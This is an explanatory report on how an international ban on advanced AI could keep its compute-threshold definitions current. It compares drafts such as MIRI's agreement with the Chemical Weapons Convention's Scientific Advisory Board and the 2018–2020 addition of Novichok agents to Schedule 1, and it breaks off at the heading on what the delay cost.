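# Keeping the definitions of an AI ban up to date through standing technical advisory bodies

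## What does a ban have to define, and how do its definitions go out of date?

An international ban is a treaty in which states promise not to make, keep or use something, and its text has to define that thing. A technical definition reflects what the drafters knew when they wrote it. As chemists make new compounds and engineers find cheaper methods, the definition comes to cover less than the drafters intended. Some treaties and laws therefore set up a standing technical advisory body, a permanent group of experts who follow the science and advise those who can change the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has such a body, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not. More recently, researchers who fear the most powerful AI systems have begun to draft treaties that would forbid anyone to build them, and AI methods change from one year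 to the next.

### Purpose, list and number

The CWC defines chemical weapons by purpose. Article II counts any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

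Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the treaty forbids all uses of toxic chemicals except four kinds. A waterworks may therefore hold tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The rule also covers any newly invented compound as soon as someone makes it to poison people.

The same treaty also has three Schedules, which list chemicals and families of chemicals. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes Schedule 1 as covering chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or weapon ingredients, and Schedules 2 and 3 as covering chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. Schedule 3 contains the ones that industry handles most widely. A customs officer or factory manager can look up a compound in a list and get an answer, but a list cannot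 cover compounds that its drafters did not know about or chose to leave off.

Drafters can also draw the line at a measured quantity, as most proposals for an AI ban do. The quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The fullest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues for halting the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The paper's example treaty, the MIRI draft agreement, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring by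 the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither.

The CWC also uses numerical limits. A plant that can make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals concerned does not count as a chemical weapons production facility. This limit has needed no scientific updates, because a tonne of sarin is as poisonous now as it was when the treaty opened for signature in 1993. Limits on training compute are harder to maintain, mostly because the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model as training methods improve.

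### What a treaty forbids and what it inspects

The definitions in an arms treaty set both the prohibition and the scope of verification, meaning what parties must declare and where inspectors may routinely go. In the CWC, the general purpose criterion sets the prohibition, and the Schedules determine declarations and inspections. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the Schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

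A state that runs a small production facility for a Schedule 1 chemical must describe the facility to the OPCW, admit inspectors and declare each year's planned activities in advance. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt. A chemical missing from the Schedules is not subject to these checks, though it is still illegal as a weapon. This was true of the Novichok nerve agents for the treaty's first 23 years, until the CWC's parties added them to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020. An outdated list therefore leaves the prohibition intact but undermines verification. That is a serious loss, because states then learn of a violation from intelligence services or from a poisoning.

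A ban that relies on a number has less to fall back on when training methods improve. The MIRI draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring and approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. If better methods allowed a developer to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^23 operations, the run would still need approval, but the limit would not forbid it. If the requirement later fell below 10^22, nobody would have to report the run, so the same improvement in methods would have defeated both prohibition and verification. The draft also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence, which is closer to a definition by purpose. However, that clause covers research rather than training runs, and an inspector would find it much harder to apply than a count of operations.

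### Why drafters count operations

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them by exposing the model to data. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the MIRI draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 such chips running for a week, or a hundred running for a year, if they never fell below their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 7 million dollars, assuming an optimistic rental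 price and excluding staff and experiments. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then cost about 700,000 dollars.

Training begins with pre-training, a large run on a very large amount of data. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good results. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task, and it uses compute separate from training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) collected the existing legal thresholds for training compute and found that none imposes any duty on inference.

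A ban that limits training compute has to define even that term. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under one of the Act's recitals, this total includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and that developers repeat it too often for regulators to keep re-measuring. The percentage dates from 2024 and is a weak guide to current practice. Without a shared definition, two states could sign a treaty with the same compute limit and apply it to different models.

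The main argument for using compute rather than other measures is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because training runs are expensive and carefully planned. Testing what a model can do requires the model to exist already, which is what a ban is meant to prevent. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that training requires compute, that compute is objective and quantifiable, and that outsiders can verify how much was used afterwards. According to Heim and Koessler, the companies that rent out chips could do some of this checking without seeing a model's design or its data.

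Compute also depends on physical chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that a handful of firms control the supply of AI chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore, in principle, follow each new chip from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the buildings it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search by governments would find more. It is unclear how many small sites such a search would find, because they resemble ordinary buildings.

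Compute is only a proxy for danger. More compute tends to lower a model's training error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter. Crossing it should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine most of what happens next. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things being equal, the threshold should be higher when the consequences of crossing it are stricter.

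The MIRI draft, by contrast, prohibits training above a limit ten times lower than the one at which the EU asks for notification and tests. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Readers who put the chance of catastrophe near the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues cite will probably find this persuasive. Others will notice that the draft would forbid anyone to train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limits that Koopmanschap and Barten gathered from various proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

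### How a fixed number drifts

Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find better methods and data that let them reach a given capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the improvement either as the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model or as the rise in capability at the same compute. A ban that sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP therefore permits stronger models over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the yearly fall in required compute ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. According to the paper, regulators will first have to lower the threshold, and if the fall continues, dangerous training will eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor.

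Heim and Koessler point out that regulators might need to raise a threshold rather than lower it if models above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips bring so many small developers over it that oversight becomes unmanageable. A body that revises limits would therefore need evidence about risk as well as efficiency.

The useful measure of how well a rule keeps up with technology is its updating lag, the time between a change in the technology and the entry into force of the rule that addresses it. If a given capability needs *g* times less compute each year, after a lag of *L* years a compute limit of *T* permits models that would have needed *T* × *g*^*L* when the drafters set the limit. At the lowest estimate, a threefold gain per year, a two-year lag makes the limit nine times looser than intended.

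The lag in updating a definition ends on a date in the legal record, but deciding when it began takes judgement. For Novichok agents, the lag was about two years if counted from the Salisbury poisoning of 2018, or eleven if counted from the first publication of their structures. Algorithmic efficiency improves in many small steps, with no single event to count from, so a treaty would have to specify how large a change requires a response.

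### Where matters stood in December 2026

No international ban on AI development was in force in December 2026, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had opened a channel for talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the talks would begin by November. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries aimed to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims would limit what AI systems anyone may build.

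After the meeting, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, according to Bessent, there was also an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

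Work at the United Nations was at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He wants the framework within a year, built from compatible national approaches. The summit's declaration is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

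Two days earlier, a conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons had agreed to keep working towards a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the UN has discussed such weapons since 2013. The Geneva forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block a result, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). If an AI treaty needed consensus to revise its limits, any party could likewise block a revision.

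Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. For now, evidence about how such a ban might stay current has to come from drafts like theirs, national and European laws that already contain compute thresholds, and older treaties. Among those treaties, the CWC provides a completed example, since its parties made the first change to its Schedules by consensus in November 2019.

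## What does the chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board do, and who acts on its advice?

The CWC's standing technical advisory body is the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), a panel of 25 experts at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty from The Hague. The SAB follows chemistry and neighbouring sciences and reports on anything that might affect the treaty. It only advises, and governments make the decisions through two bodies. Every member state has a seat in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year, and an Executive Council of 41 states runs the organisation's business between those meetings. Nearly all of the SAB's work reaches governments through the Director-General, who heads the permanent staff, called the Technical Secretariat.

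### How the treaty came to have a science board

The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* describes how France proposed a scientific council in 1987, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. The French argued that new science could undermine verification, and two years later they added that science stands above national interests and could supply an objective assessment. The idea was vague enough that nobody had much reason to object. As the treaty text took shape, the negotiators deliberately left parts of it vague, above all whether the Director-General or the member states would be in charge of the experts.

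Under Article VIII, paragraph 21(h) of the treaty, the Conference directs the Director-General to set up the SAB, so that the Director-General can give specialised advice to the Conference, the Council and individual states. Under paragraph 45, the Director-General consults the states, appoints members for their scientific expertise and may form temporary working groups on particular questions. Formally, then, governments receive their advice from the Director-General, and the SAB's job is to enable the Director-General to give it. Paragraph 22 requires the Conference to take scientific developments into account when it reviews the treaty every five years.

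A Preparatory Commission worked on the treaty's practical arrangements from January 1993 to April 1997 but failed to agree on the SAB's terms of reference, because the signatories still disagreed about the Director-General's role. Once the treaty entered into force, they could no longer put the matter off. The new Director-General and a facilitator worked on a text with the member states through 1997, and the Conference adopted it on 5 December. The SAB first met in September 1998, eleven years after the French proposal. Governments took that long to create a body that cannot bind any of them, so the drafters of an AI treaty with a stronger technical organ should expect a harder negotiation.

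### Who sits on it, and under what rules

Member states nominate candidates, and the Director-General chooses 25 of them after consulting the states. Members come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence organisations. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the selection must cover the relevant scientific fields and give each region a fair share of seats. Members must be citizens of member states. They serve three-year terms, with at most two in a row. Although governments nominate them, they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their government or employer.

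The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict on paper. Members must tell the Director-General at once about any activity that could affect their impartiality or appear to. The Director-General then informs the other members and can ask the person to give up the activity or withdraw from the SAB's work. Members must also report any colleague's conflict they know of. Each year, members disclose who paid for them to attend extra meetings. The Director-General can dismiss a member for just cause, such as a breach of confidentiality.

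The SAB meets behind closed doors, its members sign secrecy agreements, and observers need the Director-General's written permission to attend. Formal messages to governments go through the Secretariat. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since members may handle confidential documents about chemical plants or weapons. But the same rules give the Director-General a good deal of influence over the experts, including the power to appoint them, add any item to their agenda and control their official correspondence.

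Two other rules protect the experts' findings. The SAB works by consensus, but if its members cannot agree on a conclusion, their report should record the minority view. A single dissenting expert therefore cannot block a report the way a single government can block a result in a forum that needs consensus. The SAB must also attach each working group's report, unchanged, to its own annual report, though it can criticise the group's findings.

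The board's funding is a weaker point. The Conference's 1997 decision covered travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year and required that any further meetings cost the OPCW nothing. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board Documents*, a dated list of the board's papers, includes five appeals for voluntary contributions between 2015 and 2022. The European Union and the United States paid for the working group on AI, and China hosted one of its meetings. When rival powers support the same project, no single donor can easily steer it. But an AI body that depended on voluntary contributions from the states it was meant to restrain would have more trouble convincing outsiders that it was independent.

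### From a question to a decision

The Director-General may put any relevant question to the SAB, and the Council or the Conference can ask the Director-General to call a special meeting. The SAB can also raise a subject itself, because its standing duties include reporting on new science. The working group on AI came about through a combination of these routes.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's final report, traces the SAB's interest to 2012, when its members noted the growth of chemical databases. In 2018 they devoted a section of a report to big data, informatics and AI, and in June 2022 they held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. In 2023 they recommended that the OPCW watch the field closely. The Director-General called in ten outside experts in April 2024, two of them SAB members. The SAB recommended a temporary working group on AI at its session in late May,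 and the Director-General agreed in a published response (OPCW, 2024).

A temporary working group gets a specific question and a deadline, and a member of the Scientific Advisory Board chairs it. The AI group had 15 members from 14 countries and a mandate that covered 2025. The members met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, held regular online meetings and heard 26 presentations. Their report came out on 3 March 2026.

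Under the rules, the SAB then reviews such a report and sends its comments to the Director-General. On 10 March, the SAB had yet to adopt the AI report, and the Director-General would decide whether to endorse it after that (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The SAB's next session was scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026 (OPCW, 2025). Governments could read the report before either step because it was already on the OPCW's website.

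The Director-General usually replies to the SAB's reports quickly. The OPCW's list of SAB papers gives the dates of both report and reply for nine sessions between 2012 and 2023, and OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) adds a tenth. These replies took between 26 days and a little over three months. Most of the delay therefore comes before the reply, while the experts work, or after it, while governments consider what to do.

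The AI group's report came out 21 months after the SAB's recommendation. That delay is often acceptable in chemistry, but it would be too long for a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, a limit on training compute would become nearly seven times looser in that time, before any government had voted on a change.

After the reply, the matter passes to the member states. The Secretariat briefed the Council on the AI group's work in March 2026, and 18 delegations spoke. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision on it. A recommendation that needs the Conference's approval normally starts with talks between individual states, then goes through the five regional groups and the Council. The Conference usually sees a text only after the Council has agreed on it.

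Advice can stop at any point on this route. The SAB's members may disagree, the Director-General may decline a recommendation, or the Council may listen to a briefing without acting on it. The terms of reference set no deadline for any of these steps and do not oblige the Council or the Conference to answer the SAB. The SAB has the least influence over the Schedules themselves, because only a state can propose a change to the lists and the SAB's role is to comment on the proposal.

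### What the working group on AI concluded

The working group studied the near-term effects of AI on chemistry and on the OPCW's own work, deliberately leaving aside more speculative possibilities. It found that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the treaty. For example, retrosynthesis software works backwards from a target molecule to the ingredients and steps needed to make it, and other models predict how toxic a compound will be. The OPCW could use such tools to anticipate poisons that the Schedules do not list, but a hostile chemist could use them to design one with less time and training. The group also worried about automated laboratories that people can operate remotely, because they reduce the need for hands-on skill and so could change the signs by which outsiders recognise a weapons programme.

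The 16 recommendations cover monitoring, outreach, verification, the OPCW's readiness and help for member states. The group wants the Secretariat to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to platforms that anyone can use without a check. It also wants a list of warning signs of misuse, such as odd patterns of queries on those platforms. The group recommended that the Secretariat hire data scientists and build software to process states' declarations, with people reviewing the results.

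Recommendation 14 is the most relevant to keeping a definition up to date. The group proposed that the Secretariat explore AI tools to map chemicals that resemble known warfare agents and to look for new ways of making those agents from uncontrolled ingredients. Staff could then find a gap in the Schedules before somebody exploited it. The group did not propose any change to the Schedules, and a state would still have to take up a finding and propose one.

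Fifteen of the recommendations are for the OPCW or its Secretariat to carry out. Only the last also calls on the member states to act, by pairing countries with strong AI expertise with countries building it. A Director-General with enough money and staff could probably start on much of the list without a new decision by the Conference.

Governments' first reactions were mostly positive. At the Council's March session, Germany's deputy representative, Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, welcomed both the report and a new post of AI Advisor. Attas (2026), speaking for the EU in *Statement of the European Union*, praised the work of the SAB and the Secretariat on AI. Rampling, speaking for the United Kingdom in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, welcomed the SAB's recommendations on emerging technologies.

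India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among the member states, which should also consider the cost and the effect on the Secretariat's structure and priorities. It wanted any use of AI to preserve human oversight and the integrity of verification. These concerns are reasonable, but the consultations would send even a recommendation about office software back through the ordinary diplomatic process.

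The group also concluded that AI is moving too fast for any single, time-limited assessment to be enough, and its first recommendation was continued monitoring. The group's mandate had ended two months before the report came out. The SAB still exists, so its members can notice when a report has gone out of date, which is a good argument for a standing body.

### Two tests of influence

Riot control agents such as tear gas are a good test of the SAB's technical work. The CWC allows police to use them but forbids them as a method of warfare, and it requires states to declare which ones they hold. It defines them as unscheduled chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. The treaty doesn't list them, so chemists and toxicologists are needed to work out which compounds fit the definition.

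The question of which agents states must declare went to the SAB in 2013. The Secretariat published the SAB's first advice on 1 May 2014, and the SAB's response to the Director-General followed on 27 March 2017. In the meantime, its members also reported on verification, chemistry education, the storage of samples and scheduled chemicals. The SAB had funds for only one meeting a year, so it was unlikely to finish all of this work quickly. Its response gave governments a common reference for their declarations, but the legal duty to declare remained with each state, and the SAB could not compel any of them to use its advice.

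The treaty lets police use riot control agents such as the tear gas CS, but bans their use as a method of warfare. This distinction still matters. OPCW teams have visited Ukraine three times at its request, and in several cases they confirmed CS in samples from the battlefield.

The second case concerns chemicals that act on the central nervous system. Some can sedate people or knock them out, which makes them attractive to police facing armed hostage-takers. But if police release such a drug as an aerosol, a cloud of fine particles or droplets, they cannot control how much each person breathes in, and the margin between an effective dose and an overdose can be narrow. The Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that chemists had investigated epibatidine, a frog toxin, as a painkiller and gave up because the risk of overdose was too high. Five European governments had just concluded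 that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with it.

The general purpose criterion forbids using any such chemical to murder someone, but police use is harder to judge because law enforcement is a permitted purpose. A definition by purpose can therefore also go out of date. When chemists produce drugs of a kind the drafters did not have in mind, governments have to decide whether the old exception covers them.

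On 28 November 2017 the SAB's chair presented its considerations on these chemicals at a side event, outside the Conference's formal business. In December 2021 the Conference adopted an understanding that their aerosolised use is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It did this by interpreting the treaty, without amending the Schedules.

The dates show only the order of events, not whether the SAB caused this result. Governments may have taken four years to draw the legal conclusion from the SAB's science, or they may have already wanted this outcome and used the science to argue for it. Either way, the SAB could not put a decision before the Conference, so the understanding depended on states willing to propose it and persuade others.

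### Advice without power

The main argument for a purely advisory board is that it separates the science from the politics. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation by the SAB's secretary and the AI group's vice-chair, described the group's analysis as purely scientific and left political considerations to the Director-General and the states. A government that knows the experts cannot bind it has less reason to nominate loyalists or dispute each finding, and the experts can report an unwelcome result without triggering a legal obligation. Governments also struggled to agree even on an advisory board in the 1990s, and might never have agreed to a board with powers.

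Critics can fault this design for allowing delay, since the SAB's rules don't require states to vote on its recommendations, and states can ignore one without explaining why. The delay is tolerable under the CWC because its general purpose criterion applies in the meantime, but a ban based on a compute threshold would have no such protection.

The two cases also suggest that giving the SAB more power would remove only part of the delay. With the drugs that act on the nervous system, four years passed between the SAB's presentation and the Conference's decision, and a deadline for governments to vote might have shortened that. With the riot control agents, the delay came before the SAB had delivered its full answer, so more money and full-time staff might have helped, but a voting deadline would not.

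The SAB's independence is also easier to maintain because its advice isn't binding. If a panel's estimate of algorithmic efficiency automatically lowered the legal limit on training runs, companies and governments with billions at stake would care a great deal about who sat on it. The SAB's rules on nominations, disclosure and dismissal have never faced that kind of pressure.

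## Why were Novichok agents not on the treaty's lists until 2020?

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the common name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Like sarin, they kill by blocking an enzyme that the nervous system needs. The CWC's Schedules did not list them until June 2020. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, as saying that the Novichok decision was the first update in the history of the annex that contains the Schedules. The decision is therefore the only evidence of how the CWC's procedure for changing its lists works in practice.

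### What people knew before 2018

According to former Soviet weapons scientists, work on Novichok agents began in the 1970s at a research institute in Shikhany. Russia has always denied researching or producing them. Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, described the programme in the Moscow press in 1992, as diplomats were finishing the CWC. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the negotiations. The agents were not on Schedule 1 when the treaty opened for signature in 1993.

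Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* follows the later history in detail. Kelle was a policy officer at the OPCW until December 2019, so he saw much of it from inside. The early writing he cites includes a 1995 report on Russian chemical disarmament from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Chemists could do little with such accounts because they did not give the structures of the molecules. Mirzayanov's book *State Secrets* supplied structures in 2008 (Costanzi and Koblentz date their publication to 2009). Other handbooks of the late 2000s gave the name Novichok to quite different compounds, and nobody outside the weapons programmes could check which account was right.

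The SAB considered the agents in 2011 and said in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" to assess them. It summarised Mirzayanov's claims that the compounds were highly toxic and had no recorded industrial use, then declined to comment further. It also noted that some of his structures already matched a general entry in Schedule 2. Others matched no entry, including the family to which the Salisbury poison reportedly belonged.

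Peer review is a sensible standard for most questions that reach a science board, but states do not publish research on their secret weapons in journals. The SAB was waiting for evidence that would probably appear only after someone had used the agents. In 2016, scientists at a laboratory approved by the OPCW for analysing samples did publish measurements of a compound they called a Novichok. Kelle points out that even then no independent evidence confirmed that it was one.

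### From the poisoning to a proposal

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. On 13 March, the United Kingdom told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or by losing control of its materials. Russia rejected the accusation. Britain asked the OPCW to send a team, and laboratories working independently confirmed the British identification of the chemical. The OPCW's summary of 12 April called it a toxic chemical and did not use the word Novichok.

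Governments soon noticed the gap in the Schedules. On 4 April, Guatemala asked whether the incident might call for a change to the annex. Two weeks later, Italy wanted the Technical Secretariat, the industry experts and the SAB to suggest measures, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a decision on changing the lists. According to Kelle, the delegations calling for a draft did not fully appreciate that one or more member states had to formally propose a change. Six weeks after the attack, no government had made the proposal needed to begin the process.

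On 2 May the Director-General asked the SAB to review new types of nerve agent and asked member states to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent scientific papers and patents that its diplomats had already cited to suggest that Western countries invented the agents. Kelle says the documents could not support that claim.

The SAB answered on 3 July. Three days earlier, the same agent had poisoned Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess in nearby Amesbury after they found it in a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess later died. The SAB still had no data it could verify on the agents' toxicity, on medical treatment or on suitable protective equipment. It found no commercial use for any of the chemical families it reviewed. It recommended that states consider changing the Schedules and urged them to share information in ways that would not help anyone make the agents.

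Another 105 days passed before the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly asked the OPCW, on 16 October 2018, to add two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. This was 226 days after the Salisbury attack, and until then none of the treaty's deadlines had begun to run.

### The Article XV procedure

The treaty has two routes for changing its text. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties support the idea. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it, so a single state can block it.

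Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, changes to the lists in the Annex on Chemicals follow a simplified procedure, need no ratification and bind every party. Any state may propose a change, and the Director-General must assess its consequences within 60 days. The Council has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection. All parties then have 90 days to object, and if none does, the Council's recommendation stands. An objection sends the matter to the next session of the Conference, which decides it as a "matter of substance". Under Article VIII, the Conference seeks consensus on such matters but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting if that fails, so one state can delay a change but cannot veto it.

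An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period. The joint proposal went through the following steps.

| Step | Deadline in Article XV | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states submit the proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | – |
| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days after receipt | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
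| Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 days after receipt | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Russia objects | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Conference adopts the change | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Director-General notifies all parties | None | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Change enters into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The procedure took 600 days, 510 of them after the Council recommended adoption. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have counted as approved in mid-April 2019 and could have entered into force around 11 October. Russia's objection therefore delayed entry into force by about 240 days, nearly all of them spent waiting for the Conference's annual session. Article VIII allows special sessions, but the Conference took up the proposal at its regular one.

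Even an unopposed proposal can take about a year, with 90 days for the Council, 90 days for objections and 180 days before entry into force. The Conference could have set a shorter final period, but the parties kept the standard 180 days.

### Russia's counter-proposal and the compromise

Russia had submitted its own package of changes, covering five groups of chemicals, on 29 November 2018. Two of the groups were narrow versions of the families in the joint proposal. By Kelle's count, these two together covered seven compounds, while the joint proposal covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some further variants. The third group was a single additional Novichok agent. The fourth was carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve poisons that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The fifth was a set of compounds that some Western handbooks had linked to the name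 Novichok.

The Director-General's evaluation found that the fifth group in Russia's proposal did not meet the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1. The Council rejected Russia's whole proposal on 25 February 2019, mostly because of that group. Russia had already dissociated itself from the Council's consensus on the joint proposal without blocking it. On 9 April Russia formally objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so the Conference had to consider both.

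The two sides also disagreed about how much the lists should cover. Russia argued that the families in the joint proposal were so large that they might include substances of fairly low toxicity. Academic chemists worried instead that both proposals still left out dangerous compounds. A list that names only proven weapons is easy to justify with evidence, but a hostile chemist can get around it with a small change to a molecule. Listing a broad family makes evasion harder, but it also covers many molecules that nobody has ever made or tested.

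In April 2019, Russia suggested talks with the three sponsors to merge the proposals, but the sponsors insisted on separate decisions. Russia dropped its fifth group in September, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus at the same time. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) contains the official text of both decisions.

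Under the bargain, the sponsors got their two broad families, which absorbed the narrower Russian versions. Russia got entries for the single agent and for the carbamates, so the amendment also covered chemicals from an American research programme. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) therefore has four new entries.

### Why nobody acted sooner

No state proposed a change to the treaty's lists between 1997 and October 2018, and only states could propose one. The evidence on why governments held back is uneven.

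Costanzi and Koblentz give two reasons why Western governments kept quiet about Novichok agents in the 1990s. They say governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and methods, and did not want to advertise a new class of nerve agents to other countries or groups that might try to make them. Both motives are plausible for a period when the structures were still secret. But Costanzi and Koblentz cite no government document for them, so this is two specialists' account of what officials were thinking.

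Secrecy became a weaker reason for leaving the agents off the lists once Mirzayanov's book was on sale, although governments could still have worried about confirming which of the published structures were real. Fear of spreading knowledge is better documented for 2018 and 2019, when Kelle reports that delegations often raised it in discussing the SAB's advice and the proposed changes. The sponsors of the joint proposal also illustrated their families with compounds that nobody had connected with Novichok in print, as governments might well do if they wanted to list the agents without giving a guide to them.

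Lack of data explains why the SAB stopped in 2012, but it does not explain well what governments did. The SAB had little more verified information in July 2018 than it had six years earlier, and it still recommended that states consider a change. The United Kingdom publicly linked the Salisbury poison to the Novichok group just over a week after the attack, so at least one government evidently knew much more about these agents than the SAB could find in the open literature. The treaty gave the SAB no power to make states share that knowledge, and when the Director-General asked them for it in 2018, most did not publicly answer.

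Technical evidence had not been enough to prompt a proposal, but it mattered once the proposals arrived. The Director-General's staff could then assess them against the Schedule 1 guidelines, and their finding on the fifth Russian group kept it off the list.

Diplomatic caution is the explanation with the least direct support. In 2018, the OPCW's official papers generally avoided the word Novichok, and the United Kingdom raised the attack in the Council without using the treaty's formal clarification procedure. Both choices suggest that officials were careful about how they confronted Russia. Governments were mostly silent in the decade between Mirzayanov's book and Salisbury, but they could have been silent because they were cautious, had other priorities or thought the general purpose criterion was enough. The SAB had written in 2012 that the criterion covered every candidate chemical.

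The carbamates help distinguish between these explanations. The US Army had described them in patents issued in the 1980s, so there was little left to keep secret. Costanzi and Koblentz think negotiators left them out of Schedule 1 probably because the United States never turned them into weapons. They stayed off the list for the treaty's first two decades, until Russia had a political reason to propose them. Secrecy and missing data cannot explain that delay, so a chemical can stay off the Schedules simply because no government gains anything by proposing it.

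### What the delay cost

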